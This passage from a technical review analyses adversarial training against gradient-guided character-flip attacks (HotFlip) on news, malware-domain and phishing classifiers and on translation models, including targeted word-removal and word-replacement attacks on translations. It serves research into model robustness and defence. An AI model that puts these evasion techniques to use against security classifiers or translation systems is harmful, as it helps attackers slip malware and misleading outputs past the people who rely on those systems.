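After training, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked each classifier on the test set with HotFlip's beam search, using the same beam and budget as in the attack on the undefended classifier. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training and several alternatives. One added texts with random flips to the batches, and another used the embedding noise of Miyato and colleagues, adapted to characters. A third applied dropout to the word vectors that come out of the highway layer, setting a random part of their values to zero at each training step.

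The last column of the table converts each success rate into accuracy under attack:

| Training | Clean error | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 0.9173 × 0.0184 = 1.7% |
| Random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% | 0.9140 × 0.0437 = 4.0% |
| Dropout | 7.81% | 93.59% | 0.9219 × 0.0641 = 5.9% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% | 0.9197 × 0.1257 = 11.6% |
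| Gradient-selected flips | 7.65% | 69.32% | 0.9235 × 0.3068 = 28.3% |

(The dropout result comes from the 2017 version of the paper, and those for random flips and embedding noise from the 2018 version. The figures for ordinary training and gradient-selected flips are the same in both.)

Under attack, the classifier with ordinary training gets about 130 of the 7,600 test texts right, and the one trained on gradient-selected flips gets about 2,150 right. The attack also needs more flips to fool the second classifier. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but the attack still succeeds on about seven in ten of the texts it targets. The four topics are equally common in AG News, so a program that answers "World" for every text would score 25% with or without an attack. The best classifier in the table scores only about three percentage points higher than that under this attack.

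Even 28.3% may overstate how robust the classifier is. The beam search chooses flips using the gradients of the classifier it attacks, and training may have made those gradients less useful for finding harmful flips without removing the flips.

The poor result for random flips is good evidence that the choice of flips matters. Random flips rarely fooled even the undefended classifier, so it probably had little to learn from training on them. This training protected it less than dropout did, although dropout involves no misspelled text. An attacker who searches for the most damaging flips finds texts that random noise would almost never produce.

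Embedding noise does better than random flips, but it improves accuracy under attack only a bit more than a third as much as gradient-selected flips do. A likely reason is that the classifier uses some of its capacity on inputs that nobody could type. Ebrahimi and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and call such inputs pseudo-adversarial examples.

The evidence for better clean accuracy is much weaker. The error fell by 0.62 percentage points, or about 47 test texts. For two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.44 points. The classifiers share a test set, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but retraining the same classifier from a different random start could move the result by a few tenths of a point. Choosing the 20% by development accuracy may also have contributed a little to the gain. I think the result shows no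 sign that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but it isn't reliable evidence of an improvement.

### One-shot training and beam-search testing

Ebrahimi and colleagues say the test attack still succeeds so often because it is "strictly stronger" than the inner adversary, since it uses beam search while the inner adversary makes all its flips at once. This is plausible because, under the same rules and with the same number of flips, a search that recomputes the gradient after each flip should usually find a text with a higher loss than one that computes it only once.

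But the two attacks did not follow the same rules. For a text of 200 characters, they compare like this:

| | Attack during training | Attack at test time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of flips | 40 | at most 20; about 8 on average against ordinary training |
| Gradient computations | 1 | up to 191 |
| Flips per word | often more than one | at most one |
| When it stops | after all 40 flips | when the prediction is wrong or the budget runs out |

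English text has roughly one word for every six characters, so 40 flips in 200 characters is more than one per word. Take the invented headline "stocks fall as oil prices rise", which has 30 characters including spaces. The training attack makes six flips, which might produce "stxcqs fall as oyl przcfs ryse". The test-time attack can make at most three flips and might need only one, as in "stocqs fall as oil prices rise".

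The inner adversary always flips the full 20% it is allowed. The classifier therefore trains only on texts with no flips or 40 flips, while the attack at test time uses numbers of flips between those two. The classifier could learn to handle heavily misspelled texts, for instance by combining weak evidence from many words, and still rely too much on a single word when the rest of the text is clean. In that case, a better search during training would not help much unless it also produced texts with fewer flips.

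The 69.32% has at least two possible explanations. The inner adversary may search too poorly, or it may produce the wrong kind of example. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changes both the search and the number of flips. A follow-up could train one classifier on one-shot attacks with about eight flips and another on beam search with 40 flips, then attack both with the same beam search. The main problem would be the number of flips if the first classifier did much better than the original, or the search if the second did.

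The 2017 version of the paper includes a smaller experiment in which the training and test attacks did match. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a word-level convolutional network on film reviews from SST. In both training and testing, the attack replaced one word with the marker for unknown words, so there was no sequence of edits to search through and no difference in the number of edits. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate from 22.1% to 9.2%, a 58% reduction, compared with 29% for the news classifier. Error on clean text also fell slightly, from 13.95% to 13.57%.

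This is only weak evidence that training works better when it uses the attack the model will later face, because the data and the model are different and a single replacement is much easier to withstand than 20 flips.

Some of the altered training texts may no longer clearly show the topic they are labelled with. Crowd workers could still recognise the topics of altered news items, but those items came from the beam search, which changes few characters. A text with more than one flip per word is much harder to read. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that altered texts can become incoherent and suggest controlling this through the number of flips. Unreadable examples probably did little harm on AG News, since clean accuracy did not suffer and a text there usually contains several words that reveal its topic. They could do more harm in a task where the label depends on one word.

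The character-level results also come from one dataset and one architecture, a network that receives text already split into words. HotFlip's altered texts barely affected the other character-level network Ebrahimi tried them on, so there is little reason to assume that training on such texts would help every network equally. Because the training used only flips, the results are no evidence that it protects against insertions or deletions, which also fooled the undefended classifier most of the time.

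### Domain names, files and emails

Later work applied similar training to security classifiers, which face attackers with an incentive to evade them. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, studied classifiers that detect domain names generated by malware. Malware on an infected computer needs to contact its operator's server, but defenders could easily block a fixed address, so some malware generates a long list of pseudo-random domain names and tries each until it reaches one of the few that the operator has registered. The classifier reads a name character by character and predicts whether a domain generation algorithm produced it.

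Drichel and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 250,000 domain names, half from a university network and half generated by 84 known algorithms. The undefended classifier missed 94.04% of the malicious names when HotFlip made one flip per name, and 99.48% when it made two. A domain name is much shorter than a news item, so one flip changes a larger share of it. The attacker also doesn't need to keep the name readable, since people rarely look at requests for these names.

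To harden the classifier, Drichel and colleagues trained it on altered names from 32 attacks. About a seventh of the altered names in each batch came from HotFlip. Most of the other attacks shift the character embeddings and then round each vector to the nearest real character. In a variant called joint training, some batches contain the shifted embeddings without rounding.

For HotFlip, they drew the number of flips at random from 1 to 10, and for the embedding attacks they also varied the size of the shift. They did this because other researchers had found that training against one fixed budget gives less protection against other budgets. Varying the budget removes the gap between lightly and heavily altered texts that the news classifier had. They also describe their HotFlip implementation as a beam-search attack, so the search during training was probably also much closer to the search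 at test time.

Even so, the hardened classifiers had almost no resistance to HotFlip. The table shows the share of malicious names they missed under HotFlip and under MaskDGA, another gradient-guided attack that replaces half of a name's characters. The hardening results come from only one of five data splits.

| Training | Missed under HotFlip | Missed under MaskDGA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | over 99% | 99% |
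| Altered names only | 99% | 66% |
| Joint | 96% | 77% |
| Joint, without HotFlip | 99% | 65% |

Adding HotFlip to joint training raised the share of names the classifier caught under HotFlip attack from about 1% to 4%. Under MaskDGA, the classifier missed fewer names when HotFlip was left out of training. With only one split, it is hard to know how much of that difference is chance. Leaving out HotFlip also gives every other attack a larger share of the training examples, which may explain some of it.

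Drichel and colleagues caution that the high miss rates may overstate the classifiers' weakness, because they place no limit on how far an attack may change a domain name. A news item with a few typos is still about the same topic, but a domain name has no topic to preserve. With enough changes, it can look just like a benign name, and a good classifier should then label it benign. I think this only partly explains HotFlip's success. MaskDGA also makes large changes, yet the hardened classifiers catch between a quarter and a third of the names it produces, so HotFlip's search seems to find weaknesses that the training left in place.

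Training against the same attack used in the test therefore doesn't guarantee much robustness. This is some evidence that one-shot training isn't the only reason the news classifier remains vulnerable, but HotFlip supplied only a small part of the training examples here, and the attacker had far more freedom.

The hardening still helped in other ways. Drichel and colleagues noticed that the attacks often inserted hyphens, which are common in benign names but almost absent from the malicious names in the training data. Replacing about half of a name's characters with hyphens, without using any gradient, made the undefended classifier miss 99.9% of malicious names. Joint training reduced this to 40.0%, although it included no examples of this trick. For a second trick, which pads the front of a name with the letter "i" until it is 48 characters long, the miss rate fell from 96.0% to 2.4%.

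Detection of unaltered names improved as well. On 27 algorithms that appeared after the training data ended, the average detection rate rose from 75.8% to 80.5%, with improvements for 21 of them. On traffic from a company network, with the classifiers tuned to flag at most 0.1% of benign names, detection of known algorithms rose from 69.0% to 73.3%. These gains come from the whole mixture of attacks, so they don't show what HotFlip alone contributed.

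Adversarial training does not always improve clean accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that training a file-type classifier on gradient-guided byte changes lowered its clean accuracy. The training helped against attacks with small edit budgets, but the benefit faded at larger budgets.

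Some recent work on character-level classifiers chooses character changes without using the gradient. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) trained three small networks to detect phishing emails and altered the emails with DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that swaps, replaces, deletes and inserts characters. The percentages were the same as in the HotFlip experiment, with up to 20% of characters changed in training and 10% in testing. Before adversarial training, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the network. Afterward, accuracy on the altered test set was higher than it had originally been on clean emails. The best network originally scored 97.7% on clean emails and 96.0% on altered ones, and after adversarial training it scored 98.6% on altered ones.

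That result looks better than any in the HotFlip experiments, but the attack was far weaker, and Chiper and Ionescu tested the networks only against the attack used in training. The setup is also flawed because they altered only phishing emails, in both training and testing, so a network could learn to treat the attack's misspellings as a sign of phishing. This would raise accuracy on the altered test set without making the network better at reading misspelled text, and it could also cause false alarms on legitimate emails with typos. The news experiment avoids this problem because its inner adversary alters texts from all four topics, so the presence of flips doesn't indicate the correct label.

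## Training translation models on gradient-selected edits

An attack on a classifier either changes its single output label or fails, whereas a misspelling can spoil anything from one word to the whole sentence in a translation model's output. In 2018, Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradient-selected edits to train models that translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. These models were much more robust than the news classifier, but they were tested only against the attack used in their training.

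The models read the source text with the same kind of convolutional and recurrent network as the classifier. A second recurrent network then produces the translation word by word from an English vocabulary of 49,000 to 69,000 words. The loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of the words in the reference translation:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x;\,\theta)$$

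The first-order estimate applies to this loss just as in classification.

### How BLEU works

BLEU compares a model's translations with human reference translations. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the model's output that also occur in the reference, the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. Suppose the reference is "she gave him the big book" and the model outputs "she gave him the large book". Five of six words match, three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three sequences of four. BLEU is only 53.7, although the translation is fine.

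Scoring a whole test set at once evens out some of these accidents, but BLEU remains a crude measure of the damage from an attack. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how closely English translations, most of them from altered French sentences, matched their references in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.36 with BLEU and 0.50 with chrF, which counts matching character sequences instead of words. A difference of one BLEU point may therefore not be meaningful, though a difference of 20 is.

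### One edit in every word

The training loop works as it did for the news classifier, except that the attack edits every word once. For each word, it picks the flip, insertion, deletion or swap with the highest estimated loss. The vocabulary rule still applies, because without it the attack could change the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), and a model that then output "nude" would be translating correctly. Each edited sentence keeps the English reference of the clean one.

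Ebrahimi and colleagues sampled edit types in the proportions they found in the real misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk had collected. The four types account for 70% of the French misspellings, 80% of the German and 64% of the Czech, and single swaps are the rarest type in all three languages. But the attack still picks the letters and their positions by gradient, so most of its misspellings are unlike anything a person would type.

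This training takes about three times as long as ordinary training, and the extra passes through the network would account for roughly all of the added time. The factor was four to five for the news classifier, probably in part because its attack also had to sort the flips of a whole text.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their translation models needed clean sentences in the training data to reach a good BLEU score on clean text, though they give no figures for training without them. In image classification, some researchers had trained on adversarial examples alone and lost only a little clean accuracy. The translation models probably needed clean sentences because the attack edits every word, so a model trained only on attacked sentences would almost never process a correctly spelled word.

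Results from Michel and colleagues fit this explanation. They used the same three language pairs but a word-level model, and they altered only three words per sentence, by swapping letters inside them. After training on altered sentences alone, clean BLEU for French was 35.33, compared with 35.28 after ordinary training. When they let the attack substitute any word in the vocabulary, clean BLEU fell to 33.96, probably because many of the altered sentences no longer matched their reference translations. Mixing in clean sentences removed nearly all of that loss.

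### Results in three languages

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their method with training on several kinds of noise chosen without gradients. One model trained on random edits of the same four types, in the same proportions. Another trained on natural misspellings, keyboard typos and fully scrambled words, the mixture that Belinkov and Bisk had found most robust. They also trained a model, called the ensemble, on a mixture of gradient-selected edits, natural misspellings and scrambled words. The table gives BLEU scores on clean test sentences and under the gradient-based attack.

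| Training | French clean | French attacked | German clean | German attacked | Czech clean | Czech attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 5.36 | 31.81 | 5.50 | 26.44 | 5.93 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 13.60 | 28.27 | 10.79 | 22.31 | 8.60 |
| Noise mixture | 34.55 | 7.08 | 29.22 | 6.14 | 22.21 | 5.89 |
| Gradient-selected edits | 37.15 | 31.94 | 31.81 | 26.51 | 25.53 | 19.42 |
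| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.01 | 31.54 | 25.06 | 25.45 | 17.03 |

Under attack, the French model trained on gradient-selected edits keeps 86% of its clean BLEU, compared with 14% for the ordinary model. The German and Czech models trained the same way keep 83% and 76%. This training lowers BLEU on clean text by at most 0.91 points (for Czech).

The gap between random and gradient-selected edits is harder to interpret because, for models trained on noise, the attack started from test sentences that already contained that noise. The French model trained on random edits scored 13.60 on sentences with two rounds of edits, while the score of 31.94 is for sentences with only one round.

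The training also differed in more than the choice of edits. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the clean training text with a single noisy copy, and Ebrahimi and colleagues describe their training on random edits as similar. If they did the same, their random-edit model saw no clean sentences and the same misspellings on every pass, whereas the gradient-trained model saw clean sentences and new misspellings each time. The random-edit model's lower BLEU on clean text suggests that they did. A fairer baseline would train on clean sentences and new random edits on every pass.

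The other noise types allow a better comparison, because all models translated the same sentences. These are the French scores:

| Training | Natural misspellings | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Random edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 |
| Random edits | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 |
| Noise mixture | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 |
| Gradient-selected edits | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 |
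| Ensemble | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 |

The model trained on gradient-selected edits outscores the one trained on random edits in every column of the results table. Ebrahimi and colleagues take this as evidence that harder training examples also protect against weaker noise. But the gradient-trained model scores 2.67 points higher on clean text. Relative to their own clean scores, the gradient-trained model loses 13.5 points on natural misspellings and the model trained on random edits loses 12.9, while both lose 6.0 on keyboard typos. In German and Czech, the model trained on random edits loses less on both kinds of noise.

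So selecting edits by gradient shows no sign of helping with ordinary typos beyond the gain in clean translation. That gain may just come from including clean sentences in training. The gradient-trained model is still the better choice for a user because its translations score higher on every kind of text compared.

### Scrambled words and the ensemble

None of this training helps much with fully scrambled words, where the gradient-trained models score 7.78 for French, 7.75 for German and 7.18 for Czech. A single edit usually leaves part of a word intact. Changing "noise" to "noide" keeps the letter pairs "no" and "oi", but the scrambled "iones" shares no pair of neighbouring letters with "noise".

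An analysis by Belinkov and Bisk suggests that a network has to process scrambled words differently. They examined how much each convolutional filter's weights varied across its six positions. After training on scrambled words, the weights were nearly uniform, so the filters came close to averaging the letters and ignoring their order. The weights varied much more after training on keyboard typos or natural misspellings. A model trained on all three kinds of noise fell in between, perhaps because different filters had specialised in different kinds. Training on single edits does not push a network to develop filters that ignore order.

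Despite its name, the ensemble is a single model. Half of its adversarial training examples contain gradient-selected edits, and the other half contain natural misspellings and scrambled words. This mix raises BLEU on scrambled words to 34.42 for French, 28.95 for German and 21.39 for Czech. But the ensemble scores 1.5 to 2.4 points lower than the gradient-trained models under the gradient-based attack, and 1.8 to 2.6 points lower on keyboard typos.

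Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is the best model by a wide margin, based on its average over six test conditions. In French, it averages 32.30, compared with 25.20 for the noise mixture. But the margin depends on including the tests on random and gradient-selected single edits. Without them, the ensemble averages 32.97 and the noise mixture 33.03, and the German and Czech averages are just as close. The ensemble scores two to three points higher on clean text and protects much better against single edits, for which the noise mixture did not prepare its model well.

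The ensemble's scores on natural misspellings probably also overstate its robustness. Belinkov and Bisk made this noise by replacing words with entries from a table of known misspellings, which has two or three per word on average, so many of the same misspellings occur in both training and test sentences. The German table covers only 1,344 words, but they make up about 40% of the running text. The German ensemble scores 31.11 on natural misspellings and 31.54 on clean text, and a model could get such a result partly by memorising the table. The gradient-trained model did not train on the table and scores 21.72, which may better indicate how these models handle unseen misspellings.

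### Testing with the attack from training

The main weakness of the study is that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the defended translation models only with the one-shot attack used in training, which makes one edit in every word based on a single gradient. They kept the same proportions of edit types and did not try greedy or beam search. The news classifier had also been trained on a one-shot attack, and beam search still fooled it on about 69% of the texts it had classified correctly. The translation models probably have a similar weakness.

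Compute was hardly an obstacle to running a greedy search on the test sets. Each had about 1,100 sentences, and the German sentences averaged roughly 19 words. A greedy search that makes one edit per word would need about 21,000 gradient computations for the German test set, compared with 210,000 for a single pass of adversarial training.

A stronger one-shot attack was possible. The tested attack had to follow the natural proportions of edit types, so it could not always use whichever of the four edits had the highest estimate for a word. It also computed its gradients using the most probable English word at each step, while the scored translations came from a search that keeps four candidate translations, so the edits did not precisely target the scored translations.

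Another reason for caution is that gradient-selected edits lower the defended models' scores only slightly more than random edits do. The French model scores 32.72 on random edits and 31.94 on gradient-selected edits, and the differences for German and Czech are also below one point. The models may have learned to handle both kinds of edit equally well, or training may have made their gradients a poor guide to harmful edits, as with the news classifier. The published scores fit both explanations.

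Michel and colleagues came closer to running the missing experiment. During training, they altered three words at once using a single gradient, while their test attack apparently altered one word at a time and computed a new gradient each time. The attack lowered chrF for French by 23.6% before adversarial training and by 15.7% afterward, about a third less. The improvements for German and Czech were similar. These gains are far less impressive than the recovery from 5.36 to 31.94 BLEU, but the model, attack and metric were different, so the results can't be compared directly.

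Their result also says little about choosing letters, because the gradient only indicated which words to misspell. A random procedure then swapped the letters.

### When random edits do just as well

For an undefended translation model, selecting edits by gradient makes surprisingly little difference when the attack edits every word. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared BLEU after attacks that used only one type of edit:

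| Source language and choice of edits | Flip | Insertion | Deletion | Swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, by gradient | 4.27 | 4.74 | 4.99 | 4.87 |
| French, random | 6.98 | 4.85 | 5.86 | 5.20 |
| German, by gradient | 4.50 | 3.91 | 5.63 | 4.94 |
| German, random | 6.87 | 4.31 | 5.73 | 4.74 |
| Czech, by gradient | 4.31 | 4.66 | 6.30 | 6.05 |
| Czech, random | 6.09 | 5.86 | 6.62 | 5.82 |

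Random swaps do slightly more damage than gradient-selected ones in German and Czech. The gradient helps most with flips, which give the attacker the most options. A five-letter word has only four pairs of neighbouring letters to swap but well over a hundred possible flips, so a random flip is much less likely than a random swap to be among the most damaging.

Random flips almost never worked on the news classifier because they had to hit one of a few important words. In the translation experiment, every word contains an error, and BLEU requires several correct words in a row. All the scores in the table are so low that the translations are close to useless, so a difference of 0.2 points means nothing. The estimated increases in loss also have a correlation of only 0.61 with the true increases.

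Gradient selection seems to matter more once a model can cope with random edits. The French model trained on random edits scores 32.62 on text with random edits, but only 13.60 when the attack adds gradient-selected edits. Some of this drop is due to the second round of edits, but testing on random edits alone would have made the model look more robust than it is.

### Removing or replacing a chosen word

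Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that attacks on such a brittle translation system should have a more specific goal than lowering BLEU. They cite a 2017 case in which Facebook's system confused an Arabic word for "good morning" with one that differs by a single character and translated it as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. Most other mistranslations of "good morning" would have been harmless.

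The first of their goal-directed attacks removes a chosen word from the translation. It only requires a different loss. Instead of summing over the whole reference, the attack maximises the loss on the target word $y_t$ alone:

$$\max_{x'} \; -\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x';\,\theta)$$

The attack searches greedily and may change up to 20% of the characters. In one German sentence, two insertions turned the name "Auguste" into "Afuiguste", and the English translation changed from "a woman named Augustine" to "a woman named Rutgers". The rest of the translation stayed the same, including existing mistakes such as giving the year as 1931 instead of 1901.

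The gradient-based attack needed 1.9 character changes on average to remove a word from a French model's translation, while an attack with random edits needed 7.7. The figures were 1.9 and 6.5 for German, and 1.5 and 5.3 for Czech. These differences are much clearer evidence for the gradient's value than the BLEU scores after editing every word. The gradient-based attack also ran the French model about 2,300 times, compared with 8,900 for the random attack, but backward passes and sorting made the running times comparable.

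These averages include every successful removal, even if the rest of the translation changed drastically. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure. They computed the BLEU score of the attacked translation against the original and divided it by the score of an ideal attack, which replaces only the target word with an unknown-word marker. An attack counts as successful if this ratio reaches a set threshold. The gradient-based attack also did better than the random one on this measure. In one example, changing "verdammt" to "öberdammt" removed "damn" from the translation, but the ratio was only 0.52 because much of the sentence also changed.

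Replacing a word with a particular other word is harder. This attack uses beam search, with a beam width of five, to minimise the loss on the new word. In the easiest version, the new word is the model's second most likely word at that position. The success rate was more than ten times lower when the new word was the hundredth most likely.

The edited words vary in how readable they are. To turn "therapist" into "psychopath", the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", which a German speaker could still work out. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", it changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". The rule against vocabulary words permits this edit, but no translator could be expected to recover the original from the edited word alone.

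Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the removal and replacement attacks only on undefended models. Adversarial training may help less against these attacks because they can make several edits to the same word, while the defended models trained on one gradient-selected edit per word.

### Newer translation models

Later studies mostly test undefended models, and they again find that simple character noise is hard to beat. Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked two Transformer models, Marian and mBART. Their gradient attack was inspired by HotFlip but replaced whole tokens. They measured how much more a translation changed than its source sentence did. On chrF, scored from 0 to 1, this excess was 0.13 for the gradient attack and 0.25 for random typos and scrambling. The gradient attack was at some disadvantage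 because it had to follow rules meant to preserve meaning.

Burnyshev and colleagues conclude that modern translation models are only slightly vulnerable, because damage to the output is roughly proportional to damage to the input. This is a generous reading of their results. In one example, they scrambled the letters in the words of the English sentence "Cars get many more miles to the gallon", and the model returned the scrambled sentence almost unchanged instead of translating it into Russian.

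The newest large models seem much less sensitive to typos. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, put random typos into a growing share of words and measured quality with COMET, a neural network that scores translations. They estimated how many COMET points each model would lose if every word had a typo. OPUS models are small Transformers that each handle one language pair. NLLB translates between about 200 languages, and Tower and GPT-3.5 are large language models.

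| Model | French to English, swaps | French to English, keyboard typos | German to English, swaps | German to English, keyboard typos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS | 66.0 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| NLLB | 20.8 | 21.8 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Tower | 27.6 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

On clean text, all four scored between 88 and 90 for these languages, so the large differences appear only with typos. None of the open models had special training for robustness. Size and multilingual training do not fully explain the improvement, because M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS on English to French, while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did about as well as the larger one.

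Models handle realistic typos better than arbitrary ones, possibly because large training sets already contain many human typos, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They compared typos that follow keyboard layouts and typing habits with random edits of the same four types. With seven typos per ten words, the 4-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3 scored 29.68 on translation with realistic typos and 24.21 with arbitrary ones. With one typo per ten words, the scores were nearly identical. If exposure to human typos is the reason, it may protect less against gradient-selected edits, which look even less like human mistakes.

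Neither Peters and Martins nor Zhao and colleagues used a gradient-based attack, so their results do not show whether a large translation model would withstand one. Neither they nor Burnyshev and colleagues tested a model after adversarial training on character edits.

Some recent attacks rewrite sentences instead of misspelling words. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite English sentences to make them harder to translate. The reward also favours correct grammar and similar meaning. For translation into Italian, the rewritten texts lowered the average COMET score (here on a scale up to 1) from 0.63 to 0.48, and they contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals. Training on misspelled words would probably do little against this kind of attack.

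## Why the gradient estimate misses the most damaging flips

The gradient can predict too small a rise in loss for a given flip, or it can rank a less damaging flip above a more damaging one. An attacker only needs to worry about the second error. If every estimate were exactly half the true value, the flips would keep their order and HotFlip would still pick the most damaging one. But estimates that are right on average can still rank a mediocre flip first.

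Errors of the first kind are almost inevitable when the classifier is confident. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and it hardly rises until $p$ is well below 1. Suppose $p$ is 0.98 and a flip lowers the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by 6. The probability falls to 0.11 and the loss rises by 2.20. But the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds before the flip is only $1-p = 0.02$ in magnitude, so the gradient estimate is 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, about 18 times too small. This doesn't change how the flips in a text are ranked, because the same factor of 0.02 scales all their estimates.

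In translation, the same effect can change the ranking of flips, because the loss has one term for each output word and each term has its own factor. Suppose one flip lowers the log-odds of a word with probability 0.98 by 6, as above, while another lowers the log-odds of a word with probability 0.5 by 1. The estimated increases in loss are 0.12 and 0.50, but the true increases are 2.20 and 0.62. The attack would choose the second flip, although the first raises the loss more than three times as much.

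### A flip is a full step

The first-order estimate is the beginning of a longer formula. With the next term, the Taylor expansion is

$$L(x+v) = L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H(x)\,v + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. For a flip from $a$ to $b$ at position $i$, the second-order term is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial (x_i^{(b)})^2} - 2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}\,\partial x_i^{(b)}} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial (x_i^{(a)})^2}\right)$$

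HotFlip drops the second-order term and everything after it. In an image, a smaller step would reduce the resulting error, since halving the perturbation $v$ halves the first-order term but quarters the second-order one. A character flip can't be made smaller, because its vector always has length $\sqrt{2}$.

The true change in loss is the sum of the slopes along the path from the old one-hot vector to the new one:

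$$L(x+v) - L(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla L(x+tv)\cdot v \; dt$$

At $t = 0.3$, for example, the network processes a blend of 70% old character and 30% new. The first-order estimate assumes that the slope at $t = 0$ holds until $t = 1$. Training does not specifically encourage a constant slope, since the network never has to classify a blend.

A long step doesn't always ruin the estimate. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a test that scaled down the internal vector of one token at one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, then compared the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability with the first-order prediction. The median drop was within about 10% of the prediction. However, the test covered only eight worked solutions to maths problems, and the outliers that an attacker looks for barely affect a median. Shrinking a vector inside the network also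 differs from swapping one input character for another.

### Filters that keep only the maximum

Max pooling keeps only a filter's largest output over a word, so the gradient estimate can miss a harmful flip entirely. For example, if a filter scores two windows of a word, the loss may rise and fall with only the larger score.

| | Score now | Score after a flip | Maximum after the flip | Estimated gain | True gain |
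| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Window 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | +2.0 |

The network passes on only the score of window 1, so a tiny change to window 2 doesn't affect the loss, and the gradient for window 2 is zero. If the score of window 2 rises steadily during the flip, it overtakes that of window 1 29% of the way through, and the loss then climbs steeply. HotFlip measures the slope only at the start, so it picks the flip in window 1 and achieves a quarter of the possible increase in loss.

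The second-order term would not help here, because near the original text the loss is flat in the direction of the second flip and the second derivative is also zero. The error comes from a kink in the loss further along the path.

Max pooling can also make an estimate too large. Suppose the filter detects evidence for the correct topic, and the loss rises by as much as the maximum falls. The two windows score 1.0 and 0.9. A flip that lowers the first window's score to 0 has an estimated gain of 1.0, but its true gain is 0.1 because the maximum falls only to the second window's score of 0.9.

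In the HotFlip classifier, 1,000 filters process each word, and a given letter is usually in the winning window of at least some of them. Its gradient is therefore rarely exactly zero, but it leaves out every filter that the letter could influence only after a larger change. (A network that averages over positions, like the one Huang and colleagues used, doesn't have this particular problem.)

The tanh in each filter causes a similar error. A filter whose weighted sum is 3 outputs 0.995, and the slope of tanh at that point is only about 0.01. A flip that brings the sum down to 0 would lower the output by 0.995, but the gradient estimate predicts a drop of only 0.03. Flips that would silence a strongly active filter can therefore get low scores, even though they may be the ones that make the model misclassify the topic.

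### Flips that interact

Even perfect estimates for single flips would not be enough to find the best pair. For two flips $v_1$ and $v_2$ made together, the expansion contains a cross term:

$$v_1^\top H(x)\, v_2$$

Two flips together can raise the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects if their damage overlaps, or by more if they reinforce each other. The one-shot attack leaves out this interaction because it just adds up the separate estimates.

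Take a sports item that contains the words "tennis" and "racket", and suppose the attacker may make two flips. To isolate the effect of interactions, assume that the estimates for single flips are exact, and leave aside HotFlip's vocabulary rule. The gains are invented:

| Flip | Gain alone |
| --- | --- |
| A: "tennis" to "tenqis" | 0.9 |
| B: "tennis" to "tennxs" | 0.8 |
| C: "racket" to "macket" | 0.5 |
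| D: "racket" to "rarket" | 0.4 |

| Pair | Sum of single gains | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B: "tenqxs" | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| A and C: "tenqis", "macket" | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C and D: "market" | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The one-shot attack over the whole text makes flips A and B. After flip A, the classifier no longer recognizes the word "tennis", so B adds almost nothing. Greedy search makes flip A, recomputes the estimates on the new text, finds that B would now add very little, and makes C instead. That is an improvement, but it still misses the best pair, which turns "racket" into a word that suggests Business. Neither flip in that pair looks useful on its own, and greedy search can't undo its flip in "tennis".

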